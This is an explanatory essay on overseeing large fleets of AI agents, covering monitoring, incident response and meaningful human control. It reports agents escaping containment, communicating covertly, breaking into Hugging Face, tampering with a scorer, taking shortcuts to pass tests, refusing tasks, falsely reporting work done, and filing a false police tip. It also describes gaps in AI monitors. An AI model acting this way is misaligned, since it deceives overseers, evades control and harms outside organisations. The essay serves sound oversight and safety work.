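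No monitor can compare every decision with every other. The retailer's 40,000 daily decisions form about 800 million pairs, so the operator has to choose how to group the decisions, such as by payment address or customer. A pattern that spans several groups may go unnoticed.

Sometimes a single routine action causes the harm. Citing Bloomberg, The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве* reports that an Anthropic model filled in a form on a police website about a murder case. The model wrote that it might have information and that it remembered seeing someone in the area who fitted the description. Other Anthropic agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the US State Department. Agents routinely fill in web forms, so a monitor would have had to consider whether the statements were true and whether the agent should have been making them.

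Slow drift is hard to see because each day looks like the one before. Suppose the retailer's agents refuse 40% of claims, and this share rises by 0.1 percentage points a week. After a year they refuse about 45%, or 260 more customers a day. An alert that triggers at a change of two points will never go off if it compares each week with the last, but will go off after 20 weeks if it compares each week with a fixed starting point.

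Customers may be making weaker claims than they used to. To find out, the operator can give the agents the same hundred old complaints every month, in a test system that can't pay anyone. If the agents start refusing claims they used to accept, the agents have changed.

Monitors that look for bad actions can also overlook an agent's failure to act. In a case that Anthropic disclosed and Webull reported, Claude agents refused to do parts of a task, and nobody noticed until a manual review three days later. The retailer should therefore count the complaints that come in as well as the ones its agents close.

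### The right answer by the wrong method

A person who opens a case will probably look first at the result. Passi and Singh show why checking the result may not be enough. They draw on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that tests how well agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex perform ordinary research tasks to illustrate three kinds of oversight: auditing afterwards, monitoring during the work, and steering beforehand.

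In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a small light on and off. It should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged across the group. Instead, it used one fly's data for all the others. That fly happened to move at close to average speed, so the answer fell within the permitted range and the agent passed. The team discovered the shortcut only when they reviewed how the agent had reached its answer.

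The retailer could have the same problem if its agents refused claims based on postcode. They might still refuse about the right number, and the totals would look fine. An auditor has to check how the agent reached a decision as well as whether the decision was right.

The laboratory's lead researcher showed Passi and Singh a plot he uses to check an agent's work quickly. The agent had to label a fly's leg as planted or swinging in each frame of a video. A walking fly's left and right legs alternate, so the plot of their positions should show two waves that rise and fall in turn. If it doesn't, something went wrong earlier in the analysis. The check takes a moment and doesn't require a log, but only someone who knows how flies walk would think of it.

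The check can also miss mistakes. Python counts from 0 and MATLAB from 1, so an agent that carelessly moves data between them can attach every label to the wrong frame. The code still runs without errors, and the waves still alternate. The team did not watch agents continuously, so this episode shows what a useful cue looks like but doesn't test whether a person could use it in time to stop an agent.

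Steering means setting an agent's limits and instructions before it starts. The team disagreed about how much of the scientific method to include in the prompt. A short prompt leaves more of the method to the agent and makes its wrong assumptions easier to see. A long one may "smuggle a solution", as the project's supervisor put it, so that success proves little about the agent. In one small experiment, the agent did slightly better with the long prompt but cost more to run. A fleet operator faces the same choice, although writing a long instruction takes little effort per agent when 5,000 agents use it.

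Passi and Singh argue that people can intervene effectively only if they know what a system can and can't do, see enough of its work, and have some control over it. In the products they examined, developers mostly provided ways to intervene, such as pause buttons and approval prompts, which are easier to build than a usable account of what the agent did. They suggest letting a user click on part of a result to see the steps that produced it. An agent's own explanation is a poor substitute for those steps, since it can be incomplete or wrong in ways that are hard to detect.

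The fieldwork covers a few episodes in one laboratory, so it can't show how often agents get the right answer by the wrong method. The laboratory also had experts who knew what a proper analysis looked like and had time to examine each run, while a clerk with two minutes per refund has less expertise and less time.

### When one model checks another

Language models can read far more than people can, and companies increasingly use them as monitors. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) says that such monitors are now the main form of oversight for agents inside AI companies, and that developers often build them from their own models. Like an AI manager, such a monitor may share the agents' blind spots. For example, an agent and its monitor may misread an ambiguous clause in the retailer's refund policy in the same way.

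Adding monitors helps only to the extent that they make different mistakes. Suppose two monitors each miss 10% of 1,000 harmful decisions. About ten decisions get past both if their misses are independent, but 100 do if they miss the same ones. In the latter case, the second monitor adds expense and false reassurance without catching anything the first one missed.

Using a different model may reduce the overlap, but a weaker monitor may not understand everything a stronger model does. Diario TI reports that the monitors reviewing Anthropic's internal transcripts are weaker than the models they check. In October, METR reviewed Anthropic's August risk report and concluded that the risk was low mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of the safeguards. This suggests that the same monitoring will give less protection as models improve.

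OpenAI combines several kinds of evidence. One layer reads signals from inside the model, and another uses a model to examine the conversation and the agent's written reasoning. An investigating agent then reconstructs the case, and for sensitive work the system compares the findings with network records. These records are especially useful because they don't depend on any model's account of what happened. The retailer could similarly check its agents' reports against bank statements and the carrier's delivery data.

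In July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI replayed the incident and says its current monitors would have raised an alert more than 30 hours before the breach. But it expanded these monitors after the attack, so the replay doesn't show how they would handle a new kind of incident. Outside OpenAI's most advanced training work, alerts reach the people responsible only during office hours, so an alert raised at six on a Friday evening could wait 63 hours.

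Claims about coverage need checking too. METR and Redwood Research tested an earlier version of OpenAI's system and found that about 10% of the coding-agent traffic it was supposed to monitor may have gone unreviewed between May and July. If nobody had checked, any miss rate OpenAI measured on the remaining 90% would have understated the real one.

The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models before their release, describes many monitoring techniques as new, with poorly understood effectiveness and limits. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report from AISI's tests that many of the properties monitoring depends on are weakening, some faster than they expected.

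People still have little choice but to use AI for much of this work. Chen, Rabanser and colleagues point out in *Emerging trends in AI agent evaluation* that evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack relied on other agents to search the records for harmful actions, and acknowledged that this had limitations and biases. A person can reduce this dependence by regularly reading a random sample of the cases that the monitors passed as harmless.

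### Measuring the oversight itself

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) defines the oversight gap as the difference between how much oversight a process needs and how much it gets. Oversight here means understanding the process and using that understanding to control it. A company may have the staff and tools for good oversight and still not carry it out, for instance to save money. The paper proposes 14 metrics for AI companies, several of which would suit any fleet.

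| Metric | What the company records | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Red-team tests | Share of deliberately harmful test actions that oversight catches | Tests may not resemble real work |
| Defect reviews | Share of agents' output with faults, by level of human review, and time until discovery | Some faults never come to light |
| Subversion incidents | Number and severity of agents' attempts to sabotage work or hide misbehaviour | The count leaves out undetected attempts |
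| High-stakes decisions | How far AI influenced each major decision, and what oversight it had | Staff may understate AI's part |
| Time allocation | Time staff spend reviewing agents' output, among other tasks | Time says little about quality |
| Permission lists | What agents may do, and with how much human approval | Practice may differ from the list |

The red-team tests come closest to measuring the miss rate. The retailer could plant 200 improper refunds in a copy of its system and count how many its monitors stop. If they stop 180, the detection rate for refunds of that kind is probably between 85% and 94%. The result would not show how well the monitors catch kinds of harm that nobody thought to plant, or how often agents attempt such things without being told to.

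A count of subversion incidents is harder to interpret. If it doubles, the agents may be behaving worse or the monitors may have improved. Chan and colleagues therefore recommend reading the metrics together. For example, an increase in defects would be worrying if AI were also taking a larger part in high-stakes decisions.

Defect reviews can show whether human checking makes a difference, but only if the checked and unchecked cases are similar. Clerks at the retailer see the largest and most doubtful refunds, so the ones they approve may turn out wrong more often than those nobody checked. The operator could send clerks a few hundred ordinary refunds chosen at random and later compare them with similar refunds that went out unchecked. If both groups contain the same share of mistakes, the clerks' checks are preventing very few of them.

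Chan and colleagues also warn that companies would collect most of these figures themselves, and that many show a problem only after it has developed. If customers take a month to discover that an agent closed their complaint without paying them, the defect rate won't rise until then.

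## Incident response: stopping, undoing and repairing

By then, the agents will have repeated the mistake for a month. Someone has to stop them, pay the customers and fix the cause, and the total damage depends on which of these steps is slow.

### From the first alert to a new rule

Suppose the retailer's carrier changes the format of its delivery records, and the agents start to read every delivered parcel as lost. Detection happens when a monitor flags, or a person notices, that refunds for lost parcels have tripled. Attribution means finding out who or what is responsible, since a strike at the carrier or a gang of fraudsters could produce the same figures. For containment, the operator might block refunds for lost parcels while other complaints go ahead. Rollback reverses whatever the company still can, such as payments that haven't cleared. Notification means telling the people affected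 and anyone who can help, here the customers and the carrier. Finally, the operator changes the objective or a limit so that the same fault does less harm next time.

An operator can contain an incident before finding its cause, and usually should. Here, the operator can block the refunds without knowing about the new format. Looking for the cause first would let the mistaken refunds continue.

### Harm per minute

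The basic relation is simple:

harm = harmful actions per minute × minutes until stopped

If 1,000 agents each take ten actions a minute and 0.1% of these are harmful, the fleet takes ten harmful actions a minute. Over 45 minutes, about as long as Knight Capital's router kept trading, it would take 450, compared with 50 if someone stopped it after five minutes.

The time it takes to stop an agent includes the time people take to notice and decide, and the time the stop takes to work. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI research model got out of its restricted training environment. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), a monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours before someone stopped it by hand. At ten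 harmful actions a minute, a fleet with the same delays would take 1,680 harmful actions. A working shutdown would prevent 1,500 of them, while an instant alert alone would prevent only 150. Whoever acknowledges an alert should therefore also check that the agents have stopped, using evidence from outside the agents, such as whether payments have ceased.

The formula assumes a steady rate, but the rate can rise as agents learn harmful methods from one another. If they take ten harmful actions in the first hour and the rate doubles every hour, the total is 150 after four hours and 2,550 after eight. Stopping them after four hours instead of eight therefore prevents 94% of the harmful actions.

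Stopping has a cost too, and most alarms may be false. The retailer receives about 500 complaints an hour, so a half-hour pause delays 250 of them. If each delay costs $1 in goodwill and a real fault would waste $100 a minute, the pause costs $250 and could save $3,000. It is worthwhile if the alarm has more than a one in 12 chance of being real. An operator who can stop part of a fleet can act on much weaker evidence. Pausing only lost-parcel refunds, for example, would delay about 20 customers, so a one in 150 chance would be enough.

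### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face during tests of how well they could hack. OpenAI's technical report on the incident, published in August, gives these dates:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An OpenAI team sees an agent use an improvised message board, and sees forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | Responders trace a security alert to a hacking test, but on-call staff advise that they need not stop it |
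| 5 July | Responders find that agents have taken over a shared internal service, and shut it down |
| 7 July | Hacking tests resume |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the attack affected its own data |
| 19 July | A new alert points to unusual activity inside OpenAI |
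| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence linking its agents to the attack, informs Hugging Face and begins containment |

OpenAI responded quickly to the alert on 19 July. In the first hours of 20 July, its staff removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 repositories that the agents had used for messages. But the attack on Hugging Face had ended a week earlier. According to Dubach, Hugging Face itself cut off access on 13 July, and the agents' recorded actions, starting on 9 July, numbered 17,613. That is about three a minute, far slower than Knight's trades, so anyone with the authority to stop the tests had days to do it.

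The damaging delay was therefore the two weeks between 27 June and 11 July. Responders had already traced the alert to the hacking test, but nobody decided to stop it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that the company had missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. The on-call staff have some excuse, because it must be hard to tell when an agent in a hacking test is attacking the wrong thing. OpenAI also says the leaders responsible for incident response did not see how important the agents' messages were in early July, and concedes that some early signals could have led to a faster response.

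The attack also shows how responsibility for stopping agents can be split between two organisations. Hugging Face could shut the agents out of its own systems but couldn't switch them off. OpenAI could, but it didn't know what they were doing. Reid and colleagues distinguish three settings: systems in which one organisation governs every agent, shared platforms with agreed rules, and the open internet, which has no central authority. One organisation can stop every agent only in the first setting.

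### What the agents were after

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 found ways to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Most of the activity came from an unreleased research model. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved, accounted for about 5%.

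OpenAI describes the agents as cheating by looking for the test's solutions online, but METR concludes that they were mainly trying to find out how the automated scorer worked. Many had been given tasks that were accidentally impossible to solve. They soon worked out how to produce answers that would pass, but expected the scorer to also check how they had found those answers. As far as METR knows, OpenAI had no such check, so the answers alone would have been enough.

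The right repair depends on the agents' motive. If they were trying to get solutions, the company could move the solutions to where agents can't access them. If they were trying to get a passing score on an impossible task, they would still have a reason to tamper with the scorer. The company would then have to remove such tasks, or let agents report a task as impossible with no loss of score. OpenAI accepts that impossible tasks contributed, along with the model's persistence and the messages between agents.

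METR's conclusion is plausible, but it rests on the agents' written reasoning, which its investigators read largely with the help of AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and did not examine the company's response, so the account of what staff did on 27 June is OpenAI's own. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the causes of the most serious ones, ideally through independent researchers.

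OpenAI's first repair shows why a repair needs to address the cause. The company rebuilt the shared service within about six hours of opening the incident on 5 July, and blocked the weaknesses that agents had used. By 8 July, agents were back on the internet and had a new message board. The model behind them had been in training while the earlier board existed, and rebuilding a server does not undo what a model has learned. After the September incident, OpenAI decided to start a fresh training run rather than resume training the model involved, TechSpot reports.

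OpenAI also changed its rules for responders, who should now pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert of the most severe kind is false. It is also defining which behaviour requires escalation and who may stop, isolate or restart a system. On 27 June, a pause rule like this would have required on-call staff to justify letting the test continue. But the run on 20 September shows that the rule also depends on a working shutdown.

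### Late notice and slow restoration

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent bypassed restrictions on an Australian government portal for statistics about Medicare, the country's public health insurance. TechSpot reports that the authorities were not told until September, and that OpenAI found no evidence of access to individual patient records. Notification was the slow stage of the response, and stopping the agent sooner would not have made up for the delay. The known damage is small, but for at least two months officials could not confirm this themselves, close the gap, examine their own logs or decide whether to warn patients, because they did not know about the incident.

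OpenAI says that neither it nor the wider AI community has a clear standard for reporting misbehaviour of this kind, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI hid AI agent hijacking of German wiki forum for weeks*. This is a reason to write a standard, but a weak excuse for delay, because a company can warn another that an agent has entered the other's systems before knowing why it happened. Early contact also speeds up attribution. OpenAI and Hugging Face compared notes on 20 July and discovered that day that they were investigating the same stolen credentials. By late October, OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

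Restoration can be the slow stage too. Suppose one of the retailer's agents deletes the order database in ten seconds. No alert is fast enough to matter, and most of the harm comes afterwards:

harm = people affected per hour × hours until restored

If 500 customers complain each hour and the company needs 12 working hours to restore the database, 6,000 customers wait, compared with 1,000 if it needs two hours. With one backup a night, the company may also permanently lose up to a day of orders. If the agent's permissions let it delete the backup as well, there may be nothing to restore. The company should therefore keep the backup where agents cannot access it and have staff practise restoring it, because an untested backup may be incomplete.

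### Stopping 5,000 agents

A fleet of agents is harder to stop than a factory machine because the agents run in many places and can start others. If the operator stops 100 agents a minute while the rest start 120, the fleet keeps growing. The operator should first withdraw permission to start new agents, then cut access to payments and messages, and then stop the agents.

Orphaned sub-agents, which keep running after their parent has stopped, may not be on anyone's list of active agents. Permissions that expire can still cut off their access. If each agent's access lapses after five minutes unless a central service renews it, the operator can stop the renewals, and even a forgotten agent will lose access within five minutes. But a fault in the renewal service would stop the whole fleet.

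Fully stopping a group of agents can take days. OpenAI staff reported on 23 July that they had shut down all work involving the family of research models behind the attack, but on 29 July they found another version and shut that down too. Stopping an agent does not remove what it created. On 19 July, agents from a different internal model found keys that earlier agents had left in OpenAI's systems and used them to regain administrator access. OpenAI is now building tools that can halt tests by type of agent, task or workload.

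Stopping an agent mid-task can also leave records incomplete. If an agent stops after paying a refund but before recording it, the complaint still looks unpaid, and the next agent may pay it again. The retailer can prevent this by giving each refund a unique number and having the payment system reject any number it has already processed. For tasks with several steps, agents should also record each step before taking it, so that someone can later finish or reverse the task.

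Other services may also depend on the fleet. If the warehouse sends replacement kettles only when an agent approves them, stopping the agents also stops those shipments. An 11-day stop would leave 55,000 unanswered complaints. If the fleet's limits let it handle only 10% more complaints than usual each day, it would need 110 days to catch up. An operator who knows this will hesitate to stop the fleet, so the retailer needs a way to do the most urgent work without agents, even if it is slower, and should rehearse it.

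### Pausing training

For an AI developer, containment can mean pausing the training of its models. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks. Fortune reported on 18 August that OpenAI's largest planned runs remained on hold while smaller ones continued (*OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, 2026). The September pause was broader, covering training, evaluation and the use of its most capable models with tools. Condon (2026) reported that the company would resume only when confident that it had additional safeguards, and that it expected to pause again (*OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*).

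OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. But it did not announce the restart until 23 October, so for three weeks people outside the company might have thought the pause was still in force.

OpenAI used the pause to have teams of agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents succeeded by exploiting previously unknown flaws, which the company fixed before it restarted training. This is good evidence that the pause was useful, but weaker evidence that the repaired systems are secure, because OpenAI says only that it found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research reported further weaknesses from a review earlier in the year, including one that could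 have kept hundreds of an agent's actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this.

Unlike OpenAI's pauses, a pause can also be a form of prior control, made before anything goes wrong. On 30 November, Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no incident had prompted the delay, according to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026). He also said that the company would extend the delay if safety had not improved enough by January. Smaller research projects continued, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

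### Can a good response replace prior control?

For some work, staff can correct mistakes afterwards instead of approving every action in advance. Suppose the retailer's agents get 1% of their 5,000 daily parcel traces wrong. Approving every trace at two minutes each would take clerks 167 hours a day, while correcting 50 mistakes at ten minutes each would take a little over eight. The mistakes are frequent enough for staff to get good at fixing them, customers soon report a missing parcel, and a second trace corrects most of the mistakes.

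A fast response cannot prevent harm that occurs before anyone notices the problem. If each day the agents wrongly refuse 25 customers who write in Polish, and the retailer finds out after 90 days, 2,250 people have lost out, whether the fleet then takes a minute or an hour to stop. Rare failures are also difficult because staff get no practice at handling them. Rehearsals can help, and a monthly test of the shutdown might reveal a fault in it before a real incident, but people can only rehearse failures they have thought of.

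Irreversible harm is the clearest case for prior control. Hugging Face could replace its stolen passwords, but the agents had also downloaded four of its private code repositories, and nobody can undo that. Even a few irreversible actions can account for most of the loss. Suppose that of the 450 harmful actions in 45 minutes, the company can undo 99% for $5 each, while the other 1% are irreversible and cost $50,000 each. The expected loss is about $227,000. Stopping the fleet after five minutes would reduce it to about $25,000. Blocking the irreversible actions in advance would reduce it to about $2,200, even if the company took 45 minutes to stop the rest.

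## What meaningful control requires, and whether a fleet operator has it

Blocking an irreversible action in advance affects every case the fleet will handle, including the ones nobody sees. Whether this gives the operator control over those cases depends on what counts as control. The same problem arose earlier in the debate over autonomous weapons, where many governments and campaigners agreed that the use of force should stay under "meaningful human control", but policymakers and designers had no detailed account of what makes control meaningful.

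### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, give an account of what meaningful control requires. They note that a person can be present without being in control, such as someone who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on. They then borrow a theory from the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, in which a person controls an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is her own. Someone with severe agoraphobia fails the first condition if she sees a person in danger in the street and knows she ought to help, but is unable to go outside.

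Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend this theory to actions people carry out through machines, and propose two necessary conditions. One is tracking, which means the system responds to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances. The system acts on such a reason when it applies, and would act differently if it did not apply.

Good results don't prove tracking. In one of their examples, software seemed to tell wolves from huskies very well, but it relied on the snow in the pictures. Most of the wolves in its training pictures stood in snow, so it would have labelled a husky in snow as a wolf. Agents that refused claims by postcode would fail tracking in the same way, because nobody at the retailer considers a postcode a reason to refuse a claim.

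Tracing means that the system's behaviour leads back to at least one person who designs or uses it, who understands what it can do and what effects it may have, and who knows that others may rightly hold her to account for those effects. A drunk driver may be incapable of control at the moment of the crash, but the crash traces back to his decision to drink.

The same person needs to understand both the system's limits and their own responsibility for it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but leave responsibility to the commanders, who accept it but overestimate the weapon. None of them meets the condition, although they all mean well and have the necessary knowledge between them.

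Someone can meet both conditions and still do wrong. A commander who knowingly uses a weapon that cannot distinguish civilians from soldiers, because that suits his plan, has meaningful control of it. A retailer could likewise have excellent control of a fleet that it uses to cheat people.

### Four properties to build for

These conditions are of little use to an engineer as they stand. *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021) turns them into four properties that a team can design for.

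| Property | What it means | A question for the retailer |
|---|---|---|
| A moral domain | Someone has defined where the system ought to operate, as well as where it can | May agents accuse a customer of fraud, or only recommend it? |
| Compatible representations | People and agents have matching pictures of the task and of each other's limits | Do the clerks and the agents mean the same thing by a fair claim? |
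| Matching powers | A person's responsibility does not exceed her authority, and her authority does not exceed her ability | Can the operator find out whether the refund rule is wrong, as well as change it? |
| Explicit links | Staff can connect what an agent did with the human decisions behind it | For any refusal, can staff find the rule and the person who wrote it? |

The links between decisions and consequences have to work in both directions. Whoever makes a decision with moral consequences should know at the time that it has them, even if agents carry it out months later, and anyone who sees a consequence should be able to trace it back to the decision.

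One of their examples is close to a fleet operator's position. An employer has software score recorded job interviews by facial expression, choice of words and tone of voice. The employer sets the pass mark, and the software compiles the list of candidates who go through. Nobody receives an explanation of the scores. The employer has authority over the whole process but can change only the pass mark. Moving it lets more or fewer people through but never puts a candidate above someone with a higher score. If the software marks people down for a stammer, changing the pass mark won't correct that.

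### Oversight is not yet control

Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, distinguish control from oversight, terms that many policies use interchangeably. They say control happens before or during operation and acts on the operation itself, while oversight happens at the level of policy and governance, or after the fact. A refund cap that the payment system enforces is control. An audit of last month's refusals and a board's review of the whole programme are both oversight.

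Oversight can prevent harm only by triggering some form of control. An alert about a surge in refunds does not prevent harm if nobody can block refunds. Knight Capital's staff faced a similar problem when they watched their positions grow. Manheim and Homewood also cite research finding that company directors cannot control, monitor and oversee a company at the same time. An organisation that promises that one person will do all three is probably promising too much.

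They suggest a crude measure for organisations that have nothing better:

share of failures put right = coverage × detection × remediation

The retailer's random audit of ten cases a day covers 0.2% of complaints. If the auditor recognises 80% of the wrong refusals in the sample and the company repairs 90% of those, the audit corrects about 0.14% of all wrong refusals. The operator can use such an audit to estimate how often the agents are wrong, but it helps almost none of the customers they wrongly refused. A right to ask for a human decision would help far more of them. If 40% of wrongly refused customers used it, and the other two rates stayed the same, the company would correct about 29% of wrong refusals.

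### Five settings and a million cases

The cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby gave a general reason in 1956 why a person with a few settings may be unable to cope with very many cases. In his model, a disturbance occurs, a regulator sees it and picks a response, and the two together determine the outcome. Ashby assumed that no single response leads to the same outcome for two different disturbances. Each response can then produce the desired outcome for at most one disturbance, so a regulator with five responses can get the right result in at most five cases. More generally:

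number of different outcomes ≥ number of disturbances ÷ number of responses

A regulator with five possible responses to a million different cases will leave at least 200,000 different outcomes, however it chooses its responses. Ashby called this the law of requisite variety. It is often written in bits, the number of yes-or-no choices needed to pick one item from a set. A million cases amount to 19.9 bits and five responses to 2.3, so at least 17.6 bits of variation remain.

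If the five settings are dials with ten positions each, they allow 100,000 combinations, and the minimum number of outcomes falls to ten. But this calculation overstates the fleet operator's control, because Ashby's regulator chooses a response after seeing each disturbance. The operator chooses one combination in the morning and applies it to every complaint that day, so he has no variety from one complaint to the next.

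If the fleet handles different complaints differently, the agents are supplying the variety of responses. The same thing happens when a manager hires clerks, and Ashby observed that a well-organised team can far exceed one person's capacity. His law rules out the operator doing the regulating alone.

How much the law of requisite variety rules out depends on its assumption that different disturbances need different responses, which often fails. If a million complaints fall into five kinds that need five treatments, five responses are enough. A $200 cap stops every larger refund, whatever fault produced it, and a backup restores a database however an agent deleted it. *The Status of Requisite Variety* (Dewhurst, 1991) calls the law a limited tautology and warns that treating it as an empirical truth may lead designers to overlook effective controllers. This seems right. The law follows from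 its assumptions, so the open question for a fleet is which harms meet them. Overpayment doesn't, because one cap covers every case. Unfair refusal comes much closer, since what makes a refusal unfair differs from one customer to the next.

Ashby was also writing about control in the engineering sense of a causal influence on results. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems*, which applies the tracking condition to cars, contrasts the engineering view with a theory in which control depends mainly on how far behaviour varies with the controller's reasons. On that theory, a person with few settings could still have control if the agents respond to reasons that the settings don't express.

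### The sceptical argument

A sceptic can nevertheless argue that the fleet operator lacks meaningful control where it matters most:

1. A person has meaningful control over a case only if what happens in it answers to that person's reasons.
2. The fleet operator acts on the fleet only through objectives, budgets, limits and the stop.
3. These instruments fix averages and bounds, and leave open what happens in any single case.
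4. Some of what matters morally lies in single cases.
5. The operator therefore lacks meaningful control over those cases.

Premise 1 restates the tracking condition for one person and one case. Premise 2 describes the operator's job, except for the few cases that agents escalate. The sceptic can set those cases aside because a person decides them.

An example supports premise 3. Suppose two fleets each refuse 2,000 complaints a day and pay 3,000 refunds, which total $60,000 and never exceed $200 each. The first fleet refuses only people without a fair claim, while the second refuses 20 honest customers and pays 20 dishonest ones instead. The operator's settings permit both fleets, and the second fleet's few extra reopened complaints would be indistinguishable from normal daily variation.

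Premise 4 is hard to deny. The woman with the broken kettle is complaining about the company's decision to refuse her, and the company does not answer that complaint by showing her that its refusal rate is correct.

Reviewing every case would not solve the problem, even if someone could do it. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) uses the running example of an agent that manages the correspondence of a professor who leads a research group. Over a week, the agent declines several meetings, each for a good reason, because the slot has gone or the request came late. But students tend to ask at short notice, so most of the people it turns away are students, and the professor cares a great deal about supervising them. She could have approved every refusal and still objected to the week as a whole. An operator therefore needs agents to respond both to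 reasons that apply to single cases and to reasons that apply to the pattern across them.

### Governing by general policy

One objection is that people routinely govern this way. A parliament sets a speed limit without meeting the drivers, a central bank sets an interest rate without deciding who gets a mortgage, and a general issues orders without seeing most of the fighting. If they have control, premise 1 must be too strict.

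This is partly correct. Premise 1 is false if it means that the operator must have thought about the case. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven explicitly allow the relevant reasons to be those of legislators or policymakers. For example, a driver who stops at a red light on an empty road at three in the morning is responding to a reason that legislators had, in a situation none of them considered.

The examples differ, however, in what the policy is for. A central bank tries to influence prices and lending across a whole economy, and one refused mortgage does not mean its policy has failed. The retailer's daily refund budget is also about a total, which the operator can control completely with a cap. But a criminal law fails if a court convicts the wrong person. To prevent that, legislators rely on police officers, lawyers and judges who look at the individual case, and on a right of appeal,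 rather than on the wording of the statute. The analogy with parliament therefore supports a fleet that has similar checks on individual cases beneath its general policy, and counts against one that has only the policy.

The literature on meaningful control is most detailed for military systems. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven report the legal scholar Roorda's argument that an autonomous weapon can remain under sufficient control with nobody involved at the moment of attack, provided that commanders have followed a proper targeting procedure such as NATO's. *Meaningful human command* (2023) also focuses on command, and explores directives that people write before they deploy an autonomous system.

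Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree that control can work at a distance. They doubt that today's procedures are enough, because a commander would have to judge the weapon's accuracy, its ability to comply with the law in that place, whether an enemy could tamper with its software, and whether staff could switch it off in time. An official procedure can require these judgments without making the commander able to make them. A fleet operator who approves a new model version is in much the same position, though with less at stake.

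Baum and colleagues give another reason why the analogy with human subordinates fails. A manager can ask a member of staff whether they see why something matters, listen to the answer and correct a misunderstanding. An agent will also answer, perhaps very well, but the conversation may not change how it behaves afterwards.

The objection shows that distance and generality don't rule out control. It doesn't establish that the operator has control, because in all the human examples someone at a lower level understands what the rule is for. Whether agents can take that person's place is a separate question.

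### Agents that understand what people meant

The most serious objection is to premise 3. A cap or a score sets only bounds or averages, but an instruction in words can do more. If the operator writes that customers who relied on a delivery for medical reasons deserve extra patience, an agent can apply this to a woman whose insulin cooler arrived broken, even though the operator never thought of insulin. The agent might well have done so without the instruction, in which case its conduct would respond to a reason that nobody at the retailer wrote down.

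Baum and colleagues develop this into a method. Before the agents start, the person in charge writes a "normative agenda" that states the purposes of the work, what the agents may and may not do, the considerations they should weigh when the rules don't settle a case, and when they should refer a case to a person. Budgets and limits lack these considerations. Afterwards, the person reviews how the work went, looks for commitments she failed to write down, and revises the agenda. For example, the professor whose students were neglected would find that she had never mentioned supervision.

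This requires three things. People must be able to state their reasons, with exceptions, and not only a list of rules. They must be able to compare many of the agents' actions with those reasons at once, in a form a person can read. Changes to the agenda must also reach the agents reliably and soon. Baum and colleagues accept that if current technology can't meet these requirements for a high-risk use, the organisation should postpone the use instead of lowering the requirements.

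The cited evidence is mixed on whether agents respond to reasons well enough. One study found that language models handle ready-made ethical dilemmas well but struggle to pick out the morally relevant facts when these are mixed with irrelevant ones. A real complaint is more like the second situation. In another study, where researchers attacked live agents to find weaknesses, some agents reported finishing tasks they had not finished.

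Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require a system to respond to reasons "demonstrably and verifiably", and an operator can test this directly. The retailer could take 200 old complaints and write a second version of each, changing one fact that should matter, such as whether the parcel contained medicine. It could write another 200 pairs that differ only in a fact that should not matter, such as the postcode. Agents sometimes decide the same complaint differently on a second attempt, so the retailer should also run 200 pairs of identical complaints.

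| Difference between the two versions | Pairs with different decisions, out of 200 |
|---|---|
| A fact that should matter | 170 |
| A fact that should not matter | 12 |
| None | 10 |

With these invented results, the operator would have good evidence that the agents respond to the medical reason and little evidence that they respond to postcodes. He would also know that they miss the medical reason in roughly 15% of cases. The test takes little effort, but it covers only reasons that somebody thought to include. To find others, clerks could decide a few hundred randomly chosen complaints without seeing the agents' decisions, then discuss every case where they disagreed with the agents and ask what the agents had overlooked.

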